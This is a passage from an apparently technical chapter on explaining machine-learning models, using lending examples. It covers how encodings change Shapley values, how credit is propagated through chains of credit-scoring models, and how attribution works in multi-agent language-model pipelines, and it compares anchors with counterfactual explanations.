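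Conditional Shapley values never create the impossible person, but they still depend on how housing is encoded. Suppose half of all applicants have high incomes and half rent, independently of each other. For a high-income renter, housing gets 0.375 as a single column. When it is split into two one-hot columns under the second formula, their values add up to 0.417 with marginal Shapley values and 0.333 with conditional ones. The sums differ because the marginal calculation needs both columns to be known before housing changes the expected prediction, while the conditional one needs only one column, which reveals the other.

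Amoukou, Salaün and Brunel (2022), in *Accurate Shapley Values for explaining tree-based models*, start from the principle that the explanation of a variable should not depend on its encoding. They prove that this holds for smooth, reversible changes to one feature at a time, such as replacing income with its logarithm, if the model still makes the same predictions. The earlier example that replaced x2 with x1 + x2 failed because the new column mixed two features. The proof also doesn't cover one-hot encoding, which changes the number of columns. They show that a category keeps its Shapley value if its columns are always included or left out together, but that adding up the columns' separate values generally gives a different result.

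The errors can be large. Amoukou and colleagues tested a linear model whose coefficients depended on a category with three possible values. Adding up the columns' values could give the category the opposite sign from its true Shapley value, and the sign also depended on whether the encoding kept all three columns or dropped one as redundant. The other features' credits changed too, because completeness requires all the credits to add up to a fixed total.

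They also trained a random forest on four categories from US census data: marital status, type of employer, race and education. Education looked important when they added up the Shapley values of its columns, and unimportant when they treated the columns as a group. The two methods ranked the four categories differently in 10% of 5,000 cases. Amoukou, Brunel and Salaün (2021) computed these values with path-dependent TreeSHAP in an earlier version of the paper, *The Shapley Value of coalition of variables provides better explanations*. The 10% therefore reflects what users of that software would see, rather than the error in exact Shapley values.

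### The Owen value and other ways to explain a group

The *Owen value* gives a credit to every column but counts only the orders in which the columns of a group switch one after another. For the lender's rule, four of the six orders remain:

- A, B1, B2
- A, B2, B1
- B1, B2, A
- B2, B1, A

Income comes last in two of these and gets 1/2. Each check comes last in one and gets 1/4, so together they get 1/2, the same as the single column B. *On Marginal Feature Attributions of Tree-Based Models* proves that, for one-hot encoding in general, the marginal Owen values of a categorical feature's columns add up to the marginal Shapley value of the original feature. The paper calls adding up the columns' ordinary Shapley values "a common misconception".

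Treating the group as one feature is simpler if nobody needs a credit for each column. A user can do this without special software by explaining the whole pipeline, including the step that encodes the categories. Patel (2026) did so in *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* with a random forest that predicts income. The explanation methods received 12 columns, which the pipeline converted into 106 before they reached the forest. Occupation got one credit instead of 15, and KernelSHAP always replaced the entire occupation, so it never created a person with two occupations. The number of feature combinations also fell from about 8·10³¹ to 4,096.

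Grouping can also help with correlated features. Miroshnikov, Kotsiopoulos and colleagues point out in *Mutual information-based group explainers with coalition structure for machine learning model explanations* (2021) that Shapley values spread credit over features that carry similar information, so each can rank lower. For example, if two nearly identical savings columns add 5 points each to a credit score and employment adds 8, employment ranks first, although savings contribute 10 points in total. The ranking affects the reasons that US lenders must give rejected applicants.

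Miroshnikov and colleagues also prove that marginal and conditional values for whole groups are equal if the groups are independent of one another. In the earlier model that scored applicants by income alone, only one of the two methods gave education any credit. If income and education form one group, both methods give the group x1 and differ only in how they divide that credit within it.

Groups of features in real data are seldom fully independent of each other, and someone has to decide how to form them. Miroshnikov and colleagues propose clustering features by a measure of statistical dependence. That could group income with education, which would not help a reader who wants to know which of the two the lender used. One-hot columns are easier to group because the original categorical feature already defines the group.

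### Binned ages and merged races

One-hot encoding keeps all the information in a category, but putting ages into bands or merging categories discards some. In *SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation*, Hwang, Bell and colleagues (2025) studied banding and merging on two prediction tasks with 2018 US census data from Virginia. The first task was to predict whether someone earned more than $50,000, using 8 features for 46,144 people. The second was to predict whether someone had public health insurance, using 16 features for 25,524 people. The models were boosted trees trained with the XGBoost library, and all categories were one-hot columns.

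For age, they compared bins of equal width with bins that held roughly equal numbers of people. For race, they merged the categories White, Black, Asian and Other in several ways. One kept a single category and combined the rest, while others made two or three groups, such as White and Black in one group and Asian and Other in another. They measured the importance of race by adding up the SHAP values of its one-hot columns, the practice that Amoukou and colleagues criticize.

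The main results come from different experiments, and the model did not stay the same in all of them.

| Result | Change to the data | Model |
|---|---|---|
| For one person, age fell from rank 1 (weight 0.99) to rank 5 (0.37) | 12 age bins of equal width, with each age replaced by the median of its bin | Same model |
| Age moved by as many as 20 places for some people | 5 or 10 age bins | Retrained on the binned ages |
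| The importance of race in the insurance task fell close to zero | White and Black merged | Same model, according to the description of the set-up |

The table's last entry is uncertain because, in the paper's formal description of the same experiments, the model is trained on the transformed feature. The first result is also inconsistent with another passage, which gives the original weight of age in that chart as −0.59. Still, the general finding doesn't depend on either number. With retraining, age often dropped three to five places for people for whom it had been the most important feature, and it became more important as the number of bins grew.

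A move of 20 places seems impossible with 8 features, so the ranking must have counted one-hot columns separately. Its length therefore also depended on the encoding. If a feature falls behind ten columns that describe the same occupation variable, it has fallen behind only one feature.

### A wrong answer or a different question

Hwang and colleagues illustrate the effect of binning with four people aged 30, 40, 40 and 50, the youngest of whom is Ann. Suppose a model adds one point per year of age, and all four people form the baseline. The average age is 40, so Ann's age gets a credit of −10. Dividing the ages into "under 50" and "50 and over", and replacing each age with the median of its bin, changes Ann's age to 40 and the average to 42.5, so her credit becomes −2.5.

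Both credits are correct for the inputs the model received. Patel proves that the same holds for KernelSHAP with any model. Binning a feature such as age before it reaches a fixed model gives exactly the same explanation as applying KernelSHAP to the model directly, with the person's age and the baseline ages replaced by their bin values. The first credit explains the score of a 30-year-old, and the second that of a 40-year-old. Completeness makes the change visible here, because Ann's score rises by 10 points. A yes-or-no decision may hide it, since both scores can fall on the same side of the cut-off.

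Patel measured how often this happens, using the income model and 120 people. Patel kept the model fixed and divided age into 3, 5 or 10 bins, either of equal width or with equal numbers of people. Since KernelSHAP and LIME both use random samples, Patel first ran each repeatedly on the original data to see how much the credits varied by chance.

| | KernelSHAP | LIME |
|---|---|---|
| Binnings that moved the age credit more than re-running did | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 |
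| Median change in the age credit, relative to re-running | 2.4 to 59 times | 0.06 to 3.2 times |

Binning age changed the predicted class for at most 5.8% of people. For between 45% and 94% of people, depending on the binning, the class stayed the same but the KernelSHAP credit for age changed by more than it did in 95% of the comparisons between repeated runs. The largest effect came from three bins of equal width, which replaced every age under 41.3 with 29.2.

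LIME's smaller response isn't a good reason to prefer it. Patel ran LIME without its default binning, so it fitted a straight line to a function that changed in steps, which may have smoothed the steps away. With both methods' credits scaled to shares of the total, LIME's also varied about five times as much as KernelSHAP's between runs on the same data.

The overall rankings hardly changed in Patel's experiment. The top three features typically stayed the same under every binning, although age moved at least one place for 80% of people under KernelSHAP with the coarsest bins. Hwang and colleagues found shifts of 20 places, but they retrained their models, ranked encoded columns and reported the extreme cases, while Patel ranked 12 whole features and reported medians. Each study used only a few features and one type of model, so neither shows how often rankings change in general.

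Whether a changed credit is a defect depends on what else changed. If the model is retrained on age bands, it can no longer distinguish Ann from a 40-year-old, and its explanations should reflect that. If the model stays fixed but receives the median age of Ann's band, the credit is right for that input but shouldn't be presented as an explanation of a decision that used her real age. Similarly, if White and Black are merged into one feature, a credit near zero for that feature can't show whether the model treats White and Black applicants differently.

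One-hot encoding is harder to justify. It can raise the credit for housing from 1/2 to 2/3, even though the applicant, the information and the prediction stay the same. The 2/3 comes from treating three columns as separate features. That is reasonable for the identity check and the address check, since an applicant can pass one and fail the other, but not for "rents" and "owns", which can't vary separately.

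A user can prevent most of these problems by making a few choices before looking at any explanation. The features should be ones the reader would recognise, such as age in years and race as a single category, and any encoding should stay inside the pipeline. If the deployed model uses age bands, the user should use the same bands in the explanation and tell the reader. The user should also process the baseline data the same way as the applicant's. Binning Ann's age but not the others' would give her a credit of 0 instead of −2.5.

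Whoever prepares the data may have an interest in the result. A company could bin or merge data in a way that makes a protected feature look unimportant. Hwang and colleagues therefore recommend that audits cover data preparation as well as the model. An auditor who receives only the prepared columns can't undo the merging.

Fixing the number of samples and repeating the calculation also helps distinguish chance variation from an effect of the encoding. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (Hwang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which two SHAP runs explained the same loan refusal by the same model. The top three features in the first run were credit amount, existing credit lines and loan duration. In the second, they were savings, checking account status and credit history.

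## A credit decision made by models in series

A bank's lending model may use a credit score from one company and a fraud score from another, each produced by another model. Hugh Chen, Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee study this kind of arrangement in *Explaining a Series of Models by Propagating Shapley Values*. Such arrangements are also common outside banking. For example, one model may combine the predictions of several others, or a set of decision trees may use features that a neural network has extracted from an image. The bank's case is harder because three firms own the models and none wants to share its model with the others.

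### Two ways to query the chain

The bank can apply a model-agnostic method to its own model without anyone else's cooperation, treating the two scores as ordinary features. But a rejected applicant then learns only that the credit score or the fraud score counted against them, not what went into it. A score can draw on a great deal of data. In 2014 the US Federal Trade Commission found that a single data broker had 3,000 segments of data on nearly every American consumer.

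The other option is to treat the whole chain as one function from the applicant's original data to the decision. The explanation then uses terms the applicant can recognise, such as a missed payment. The firms wouldn't have to hand over their models, but they would have to answer queries, many of them about invented applicants. KernelSHAP with 2,000 masks and 100 reference applicants needs outputs for 200,000 mixtures of the applicant and the reference applicants, each of which needs its own credit score and fraud score. Even then, the sampling leaves some noise in the result.

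### The propagation rule

The method that Chen, Lundberg and Lee propose, G-DeepSHAP, lets each firm explain only its own model. It generalises DeepLIFT, an earlier method that passes credit back through the layers of a neural network. For one applicant and one reference applicant, it works as follows:

1. The bank explains its own model, which gives a credit to each input, including the two scores.
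2. For each score, divide its credit by the difference between the applicant's score and the reference applicant's. This gives a credit per point.
3. The firm that produced the score explains the same difference in terms of its own features, then multiplies each feature's credit by the credit per point.
4. If some of those features are outputs of yet another model, repeat steps 2 and 3.

With several reference applicants, the final credits are the averages over all of them. In symbols, a feature i that feeds the scores s1, s2 and so on gets

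Σ φi(sj) · ψj / Δsj

where φi(sj) is the feature's credit within score sj, ψj is the credit that the next model gives to that score, and Δsj is the difference in the score. Each firm can use any attribution method that satisfies completeness. The paper uses interventional TreeSHAP for trees, DeepLIFT for neural networks and the exact formula for linear models.

Suppose the bank predicts an 80% chance of repayment for the reference applicant and 60% for the applicant. It attributes −0.15 of the difference to the credit score, −0.06 to the fraud score and +0.01 to income. The applicant's credit score is 60 points lower than the reference applicant's, and the fraud score is 20 points higher.

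| Feature | Credit within its score | Credit per point | Credit for the decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recent missed payment | −80 points | 0.0025 | −0.20 |
| Long credit history | +20 points | 0.0025 | +0.05 |
| Newly opened account | +15 points | −0.003 | −0.045 |
| Change of address | +5 points | −0.003 | −0.015 |
| Income | Goes directly to the bank | | +0.01 |
| Total | | | −0.20 |

The total is right because of completeness. The credit firm's attributions add up to the difference of −60 points, so after multiplying by 0.0025 they add up to the −0.15 that the bank assigned to the score. The same holds for every score at every stage, so as credit passes back from the last model, its total at each stage equals the difference between the two final outputs. If the two people have the same score, step 2 would divide by zero, so the rule passes back nothing. The total is still right, because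 Shapley values give no credit to an input that is the same for both people.

In practice, the bank would send each firm the credit for its score, and the firm would return credits for its original features. All three firms must use the same reference applicants. The credit per point is different for each applicant, so with 100 reference applicants the bank has to send each firm 100 numbers. The models stay private, but the credits reveal something about them. A bank that collected enough credits could rebuild much of an additive credit score.

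The credits for the scores themselves are also useful. A bank deciding whether to keep paying for a fraud score can use them to see how much its model depends on that score, which an explanation of the whole chain in terms of the original features doesn't show. In one test in *Explaining a Series of Models by Propagating Shapley Values*, five neural networks predicted mortality and a boosted-tree model combined their predictions. The credits for the networks' predictions showed that a high prediction from one network lowered the combined prediction.

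### Why the rule is not exact

Take the function max(0, x1 + 2·x2 − 1), with baseline (0,0) and the case (1,1). As a chain, the first model computes the sum x1 + 2·x2, and the second subtracts 1 and replaces any negative result with 0. The outputs are:

- 0 at (0,0)
- 0 at (1,0)
- 1 at (0,1)
- 2 at (1,1)

The Shapley values of the whole function are ½(0 + 1) = 0.5 for x1 and ½(1 + 2) = 1.5 for x2. The propagation rule instead assigns a credit of 2/3 per unit of the sum, because the output rises from 0 to 2 as the sum rises from 0 to 3. Feature x1 contributes one unit and gets 0.67, while x2 contributes two and gets 1.33.

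The two answers differ because the units of the sum don't all add the same amount to the output. The first unit adds nothing, since it only brings the sum up to the threshold, and the other two add 1 each. If x1 comes first, it supplies the unit that adds nothing, and if it comes second, it supplies one that adds 1, so its average credit is 0.5. The rule credits every unit with the average of 2/3, whichever input supplies it. Chen, Lundberg and Lee (2019) acknowledge in an earlier workshop paper, *Explaining Models by Propagating Shapley Values*, that passing non-linear credits back linearly is an approximation.

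In a chain of linear models, each unit of change in an intermediate score has the same effect on the final output, so the average effect per unit is the right one to use. The 2022 paper proves that the rule then gives the exact marginal Shapley values. Only the later models need to be linear. If the bank adds the two scores with fixed weights, the linearity of Shapley values makes the rule exact however complicated the scores are, provided that the firms' own attributions are exact. The proof needs an exception for ties, where a score is the same at the explained point and the baseline. For example, if a chain computes x1 − x2 and passes it on unchanged, the Shapley values at (1,1) with baseline (0,0) are +1 and −1, but the rule gives 0 to both features because the difference is zero at both points.

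Near ties can cause larger errors when the later model is a tree. Suppose the bank's model adds 0.1 to the predicted chance of repayment if the credit score is at least 640. The reference applicant has a score of 639 and the applicant has 640, with −80 for a missed payment and +81 for a long history. The formula divides the 0.1 change by the one-point difference in score and multiplies each contribution by the result. This gives −8.0 to the missed payment and +8.1 to the history, although a probability cannot change by more than 1. The Shapley values are 0 and 0.1. Averaging over 100 reference applicants reduces the error, but one such reference applicant still contributes −0.08 to the average for the missed payment.

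DeepLIFT's second rule helps here by separating the features that push the score up from those that push it down, computing exact Shapley values for the two groups, and dividing each group's credit proportionally among its features. This gives the correct 0 and 0.1 in the near tie, but it changes nothing for max(0, x1 + 2·x2 − 1), where both features push the score up and so are in the same group. Chen and colleagues compared the rules with exact Shapley values for max(0, x1 + x2 + x3 + x4 + 100) on 100 random inputs. A modified version of the two-group rule came much closer to the exact values than the simple rule did. More groups would reduce the error further, but the computation grows exponentially with their number.

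The rule's attributions also depend on where the function is split into models. Explaining the function above as a single model gives attributions of 0.5 and 1.5, so the rule, like path-dependent TreeSHAP, lacks implementation invariance.

### The home-loan and image experiments

*Explaining a Series of Models by Propagating Shapley Values* tests the method on applications for home equity lines of credit, which are loans secured on the borrower's house. The task is to predict whether the applicant will repay within two years. The data originally included an outside company's risk score, which the experimenters removed because it was opaque. They then built their own chain from the other 22 features:

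- Three features about when the applicant opened accounts fed a boosted-tree "fraud" model.
- Nine features, mostly about payment history, fed a neural network that served as the credit score.
- The remaining ten features and the two scores fed the bank's boosted-tree model. It scored 0.681, where 0.5 is guessing.

An explanation of the bank's model alone ranked the fraud score and the credit score as extremely important. After propagation through the models that produced those scores, the age of the applicant's oldest account stood out as an input to the fraud score, and the time since the last missed payment as an input to the credit score. Oddly, a short time since the last missed payment counted in the applicant's favour, probably because the data set uses a negative code for people who have never missed one.

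To compare methods, the experimenters explained the predictions for 1,000 applicants, using 100 reference applicants. For each applicant, they replaced the five features that had the most positive credits and measured how far the prediction fell. They then replaced the five that had the most negative credits and measured how far it rose. G-DeepSHAP did about as well as KernelSHAP and IME, a method that estimates Shapley values by sampling orders of features, and was several orders of magnitude faster than either. It did much better than LIME and was about ten times as fast.

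This test shows that the method finds influential features, but it can't show that the credits are accurate. In the earlier example, 0.67 and 1.33 put the features in the same order as 0.5 and 1.5, so replacing the top feature would give the same result for both. The chain was also a simulation in which one team held all three models. According to the preprint's appendix, the team trained the models behind both scores to predict repayment, so the "fraud" model wasn't trained to detect fraud.

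The firms could also keep their models private by sending the bank every score it would need, since each score depends on only a few features. The fraud score depends on three features, so mixing an applicant with one reference applicant can produce only eight different fraud scores. The credit score depends on nine, which gives 512. With 100 reference applicants, the firms would send 800 fraud scores and 51,200 credit scores for each applicant. The bank could then run KernelSHAP on the whole chain without seeing either model, with sampling as the only source of error. This method would be slower than the propagation rule and would reveal more.

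In the image experiment, a neural network learned to recognise handwritten digits. The experimenters then removed its last layer and fed the 100 numbers from the layer before it into boosted trees, which learned to tell zeros from other digits with an accuracy of 0.998. Explaining the trees alone would assign credit to some of those 100 numbers, which a reader can't interpret. Propagating the credit back through the network assigns it to pixels instead. The important pixels were in the strokes of the zero and the empty space in the middle. The empty space gets credit only because the baseline was a set of real digits. A blank image is also empty in the middle, so using one as the baseline would give that space no credit.

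The model-agnostic methods each had 100,000 samples for this task. G-DeepSHAP was about ten times as fast as the next fastest, KernelSHAP. When the experimenters replaced the top 10% of pixels, G-DeepSHAP did better than KernelSHAP and LIME and about as well as IME. Speed matters more with 784 pixels than with 22 loan features, and inaccurate explanations have less serious consequences here than in loan decisions.

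The paper recommends the method for debugging and for suggesting scientific ideas. For high-stakes decisions, it favours either running exact methods to completion or using readable models. Lending decisions are high-stakes, so the paper's main example falls outside its own recommendation. It justifies the example by arguing that neither alternative is feasible when separate firms own the models.

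### Explanations that follow the composition

The propagation rule follows the structure of the chain but not the structure inside each model. Some researchers want explanations to follow a model's internal composition at every level.

Tull, Lorenz and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Compositional Interpretability for XAI*, describe a model as a diagram of boxes and wires. A box is a process, such as the credit model, and a wire is a variable, such as the credit score. An interpretation gives human meanings to the boxes and wires, and to particular values on a wire. In a typical neural network only the inputs and outputs have such meanings. If the inner parts have them as well, three more kinds of explanation become possible. In the credit chain, they might look like this:

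- **No influence.** The diagram has no path from income to the fraud score, so income can't affect it. Queries could only fail to find an effect.
- **Diagram surgery.** The bank replaces one part and runs the rest. It could fix the credit score at 700 or substitute another firm's model, and see whether the decision changes.
- **Rewriting.** The bank derives an output from known equations between parts. If applicants with no new accounts always get a low fraud score, and the bank always approves a low fraud score with a credit score above 700, then it must approve anyone who meets both conditions.

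These arguments depend on a structure that most trained models lack. In an ordinary neural network, every input has a path to every output, so the first kind of argument does not apply. Tull and colleagues leave open how far a model can learn a meaningful structure from data.

*Explanation Beyond Intuition* (Merry, Riddle and Warren, 2025) turns a similar idea into a test. To pass, a model's builder must explain every part of the model and every way in which the parts combine. Each explanation consists of a claim, such as "this part makes risk rise with age", and evidence for it. Explaining the parts isn't enough, because a reader who understands a model's age factor and its blood-pressure factor still doesn't know whether the model adds or multiplies them. By this standard, even if the credit firm and the fraud firm each documented their own score perfectly, the bank would have to explain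 how its model combines the two.

The test gives different results for models that people often put in the same class. A linear regression with five features passes easily. With 10,000 features, each coefficient is still easy to explain, but most readers learn nothing from "they all add up", and the features may not fall into meaningful groups. Dense neural networks fail because nothing marks where one part ends and another begins. A network with four inputs, two layers of 16 neurons and one output has 336 connections, so about 10^101 sets of connections could be considered as parts. The test is only a sufficient condition, so failing it doesn't prove that a model can't be explained.

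Merry and colleagues carried out the whole procedure for PREDICT, a model of heart-disease risk that about a third of New Zealand's primary care practices use. It has 12 predictors and three interaction terms. The explanation consists of 12 claims about single predictors, four about groups of predictors and one about the whole model. They drafted it with AI tools and checked it by hand. They say that such explanations take a lot of time and that no tools exist to help. The test doesn't measure whether an explanation is useful or whether the model is right about the world. SHAP and LIME results don't count as explanations under this scheme, but they can serve as evidence for a claim.

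Both proposals depend on finding the right parts. Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues (2026), in *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability*, point out that a neural network's layers needn't be meaningful units, because the same computation can often run in more or fewer layers. They require an explanation based on a model's structure to agree with one based on its behaviour, and they prefer the shortest explanation that is faithful enough. To find it, they allow the model to be rebuilt from simpler parts as long as its function stays the same. Smaller parts are easier to describe but have more connections between them, so dividing the model further helps only up to a point.

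The same caution applies to the chain of credit models, which is divided at the boundaries between companies. In the home-loan experiment, the fraud score and the credit score both predicted the same outcome, using different columns of the data. An explanation that follows this division attributes the decision to the two scores, but it does not show that either one measures what its name suggests.

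### Chains of language-model agents

The models in a chain can also be language models. An *agent* is a language model with a task and often some tools, and developers increasingly split work among several agents. In a loan office, one agent might read an applicant's bank statements, another might check the figures, and a third might write the decision. The messages between them are text, so the propagation rule has no difference in points to divide by and doesn't apply directly.

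Shapley values still work if the players are agents or parts of an agent. *Understanding and Optimizing Agentic Workflows via Shapley value* (2025) treats planning, reasoning, action and reflection as four modules of an agent. Starting from a baseline of default modules, it substitutes test versions in all 16 combinations and credits each module with its average effect on performance. *Who Deserves the Reward?* (2026) uses Shapley credits to train a team of agents, so that each learns from its own contribution. This method's average match scores were 14% better than those of other multi-agent methods.

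Running every combination gets expensive as agents are added, and it has a further problem in a chain. Jiang, Zhu and Zhu (2026), in *Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, point out that removing one agent changes what all later agents read, and they may respond in new ways. The same group of agents can also produce different results in a different order. The researchers therefore work from a single recorded run:

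1. Break the final answer into the items that earn marks.
2. Trace each item back to the earlier statements that support it. A language model judges which statements these are.
3. Work out which sets of agents are sufficient to support each item, and drop any agent that a set doesn't need.
4. Compute Shapley values from these sets.

In one example, agent B finds the key evidence, agent C rewrites it, and agent E writes the answer directly from B's version. B and E are sufficient to produce the answer without C, so they each get half the credit and C gets none.

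They tested the method on 50 medical questions with three agents, where they could compute ordinary Shapley values for comparison.

| Method | Rank correlation with Shapley values | Model calls per question |
|---|---|---|
| Shapley values from all combinations | 1 | 95.9 |
| Removing one agent at a time | 0.575 | 54.8 |
| Asking a language model to judge the whole run | 0.479 | 13.7 |
| Tracing one run | 0.814 | 13.7 |

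The saving of 85.7% comes from replacing seven runs with one. The accuracy is encouraging, but the three agents worked separately on different parts of each question, so they didn't form a chain. For workflows in which agents did depend on one another, Jiang and colleagues had no correct values to compare with, so they planted false statements in each agent's output and measured how far the final score dropped. The credits and the drops ranked the agents similarly, with an average correlation of 0.868 for medium and strong corruption and 0.612 for weak. Some agents contributed little content but could ruin the result when corrupted. The method's typical errors include missing a second route to the same item and reversing the sign of items that deduct marks.

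Other researchers ask only which step made a run fail. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) looks for the earliest step whose correction would have rescued the run, while *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026) looks for the earliest step after which failure was inevitable. These can differ. Suppose the first loan agent misreads an income, the second fails to notice, and the third, which never sees the bank statements, rejects the applicant. The first definition picks the first agent's step, because correcting it would have rescued the run. But the second agent could still have caught the mistake, so failure became inevitable only at the second step. Shapley values would divide the blame equally between the two steps, because correcting either one is enough.

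Finding the faulty step is hard under any definition. Many methods ask a language model to read the whole transcript, and *DCFA* (2026) notes that these get worse as transcripts get longer. It proposes tracing which steps depend on which. *StepFinder* (Zhu, 2026) uses a small specialised model. On a standard benchmark, it located the faulty step more accurately than methods based on language models and took 79% less time than the fastest of them. Some results look better than they are because they count only whether a method named the right agent. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) points out that an agent may act many times in one run, so a method can name the right agent and still pick the wrong step.

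## One loan decision explained by several methods

Suppose a lender approves a loan if the applicant meets condition A and at least one of conditions B and C. A could be a minimum income, B a guarantor and C enough savings. One applicant meets none of the conditions, and the lender refuses the loan. The baseline applicant meets all three and gets it. Each of these explanations of the refusal is correct:

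| Method | Explanation |
|---|---|
| Shapley values | A: −2/3, B: −1/6, C: −1/6 |
| Anchor | Without A, the lender refuses, whatever B and C are |
| Counterfactual | With A and B, or with A and C, the lender would approve |

The Shapley values are calculated by starting with the baseline applicant and removing the conditions one at a time, in every possible order. In each order, one removal turns the approval into a refusal, and the condition removed at that step gets −1. Removing A does this in four of the six orders, all except the two in which B and C are removed first. Removing B does it only in the order C, B, A, and removing C only in the order B, C, A.

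An applicant who reads these credits would probably work on A first, since A has four times the weight of B or C, but the lender would refuse again if only A changed. Adding up the credits would also mislead the applicant, because A and B account for only 5/6 of the refusal, which makes C look necessary when it isn't. The anchor also draws attention to A and leaves out what else the applicant needs. Only the counterfactual describes a change that leads to approval.

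### Finding an anchor

*Anchors* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2018) defines an anchor as a rule whose conditions hold for the case and almost always fix the prediction. The method tests a rule by keeping the features it mentions unchanged and varying the rest at random. The rule's *precision* is the share of these altered inputs that get the same prediction as the case. Its *coverage* is the share of all random inputs to which the rule applies. The method aims to find the rule with the highest coverage among those with a precision of at least 0.95.

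If half of all applicants meet each condition, independently of the others, the candidates for the refused applicant include:

| Rule | Precision | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| No conditions | 0.625 | 1 |
| B absent | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| A absent | 1 | 0.5 |
| B and C absent | 1 | 0.25 |

A model with many features has too many possible rules to test them all, so the algorithm builds them up:

1. Start with the empty rule.
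2. Extend each rule kept so far by one more condition that holds for the case.
3. Estimate the precision of the new rules by querying the model. Spend the queries on the rules that are hardest to separate, and stop when the best are clear.
4. Keep the ten most precise rules. Record any that reaches 0.95 with high confidence.
5. Repeat from step 2, dropping rules that cover less than the best one on record. When none are left, return the recorded rule with the highest coverage.

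*MAnchors* (2025) speeds up this search by reusing rules from earlier inputs.

The anchor depends on the population as well as the model. If 90% of applicants meet A but only 10% meet B and 10% meet C, the rule "B and C absent" covers 81% of applicants and "A absent" covers 10%. The search would then return the first rule, an anchor without A. For tabular data, Ribeiro and colleagues fill in the varied features from another row, chosen without regard to the features the rule holds fixed. Precision can therefore depend on combinations of feature values that never occur, as marginal Shapley values can.

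Anchors have also been used to explain a model of 400 boosted trees that predicts whether loans on the Lending Club website will go bad. For one loan, the anchor had a single condition, a credit score of 649 or less, which was enough for the model to predict a bad loan. Cases near the cut-off between two predictions need longer anchors. In census data, a man whose predicted chance of earning over $50,000 was 57% got an anchor with nine conditions, which would apply to hardly anyone else.

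Anchors did well in a test with 26 students who had some machine learning training. The students saw an explanation and then predicted what the model would do with new cases, or answered "I don't know". On the census data, students with one anchor answered for 43% of cases and were right every time. Students with one LIME explanation answered for 89% and were right on 68% of those. LIME users therefore got more of all the cases right, about 61%, but got about 28% wrong without realising it.

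### Finding a counterfactual

Wachter and colleagues give the example of a person with an income of £30,000 who would have received a loan with £45,000. To find such a change, they search for an input x′ that minimises

λ·(f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

where x is the actual input, y′ is the desired output and d measures the distance between the two inputs. The search raises λ until the output is close enough to y′.

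The choice of d matters a lot. Wachter and colleagues trained a small neural network to predict law students' first-year grades from their earlier grade average, entrance exam score and race. They then asked what changes would raise a student's below-average prediction to average.

| Distance | Grade average | Exam score |
|---|---|---|
| (Actual values) | 2.7 | 18.3 |
| Squared differences | 8.4 | 20.6 |
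| Squared differences, scaled by each feature's spread | 2.9 | 34.1 |
| Absolute differences, scaled by each feature's typical deviation | 2.7 | 34.9 |

A grade average of 8.4 is impossible on the usual American scale, which ends at about 4. Wachter and colleagues prefer the last distance because it tends to change few features. For both black students in their example, the counterfactual also changed the student's race to white, which showed that the network depended on race.

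This recipe needs adapting for the loan rule, which has no slopes for an optimiser to follow. The distance also divides by zero whenever one answer to a yes-or-no feature is more common than the other, because the feature's typical deviation is then zero. With three conditions, it's easier to try all eight inputs. No single change leads to approval, but adding both A and B, or both A and C, does. If B and C are equally hard to get, these two counterfactuals tie, and Wachter and colleagues recommend showing several anyway.

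These counterfactual methods don't use a causal model, so they assume a person can change each feature without affecting the others. An applicant who takes a second job to meet the income condition may end up with more or less in savings, and the counterfactual doesn't account for either change.

### How anchors and counterfactuals fit together

An anchor is a set of facts that is enough to keep the refusal, and a counterfactual is a set of changes that is enough to overturn it. Any change that overturns the refusal must therefore alter at least one fact in every anchor that holds without exception. The loan rule has two such anchors with no unnecessary conditions, "A absent" and "B and C absent". The smallest changes that alter both are adding A and B, or adding A and C, and these are exactly the counterfactuals. Someone with the complete list of anchors could work out the counterfactuals,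 and vice versa, but someone given only one anchor could not.

The anchor and the counterfactual also follow the way the rule combines its parts. The lender requires A *and* at least one of B and C. Failing either part is an anchor for the whole decision, and a counterfactual must repair both parts. Shapley values follow sums in this way but not logical rules. The anchor and the counterfactual also keep their meaning when B and C are merged into "has a guarantor or savings", but the Shapley values fail this regrouping test because the total for B and C changes from −1/3 to −1/2.

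One can check attributions against this kind of reasoning. *Towards Unifying Feature Attribution and Counterfactual Explanations* (2020) tests whether changing only an important feature can alter the outcome (necessity), and whether holding it fixed prevents the outcome from changing (sufficiency). In the loan rule, A fails the first test and passes the second. On real loan data, LIME ranked the loan's grade highest in 98% of test cases and SHAP in 73%. Changing LIME's top feature was nearly always enough to alter the prediction, and the rankings mostly matched necessity. This match isn't reliable. *A unified framework for evaluating the robustness of machine-learning interpretability* (2026), which studies models that assess drilling prospects, found cases where a feature that LIME or SHAP ranked higher was less necessary or less sufficient than one ranked lower.

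Using counterfactuals as the baseline brings the methods closer together. Against the approved applicants (A, B) and (A, C), the average Shapley values are −1/2 for A and −1/4 each for B and C. Splitting the credit for each counterfactual equally among the conditions it changes, then averaging, gives the same shares. *On the Connection between Game-Theoretic Feature Attributions and Counterfactual Explanations* (2023) proves an equivalence of this kind for counterfactuals with as few changes as possible, but notes that such counterfactuals may be less plausible. The applicant still can't tell from these values that meeting condition A alone wouldn't get the loan approved.

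Whether people benefit from a counterfactual depends on its form. *Improving understanding and trust in AI* (2026) compared counterfactuals that name a single value with ones that name a range. It measured how often participants relied on the AI, though more reliance is good only if the AI is right. Only the ranges significantly increased reliance, and only if participants could see all the features.

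### How often methods disagree on real models

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists at US technology and finance companies. Of these, 22 almost always used several methods to explain the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. One described a loan refusal in which a bankruptcy counted towards the refusal in one explanation and against it in another. Nearly all of them thought the raw numbers from different methods could not be compared, so they compared the top features, their order and their signs.

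Krishna and colleagues turned these habits into six measures. Suppose two methods rank five features of a loan application, with the sign of each credit in brackets:

- First method: debts (−), income (−), age (+), years in the job (+), savings (+)
- Second method: debts (−), age (+), income (−), years in the job (−), savings (+)

| Measure | Definition | Score here, with k = 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Feature agreement | Share of the top k features that both explanations include | 1 |
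| Sign agreement | The same, counting only features with the same sign | 0.75 |
| Rank agreement | The same, counting only features in the same position | 0.5 |
| Signed rank agreement | The same, counting only features with the same sign and position | 0.25 |
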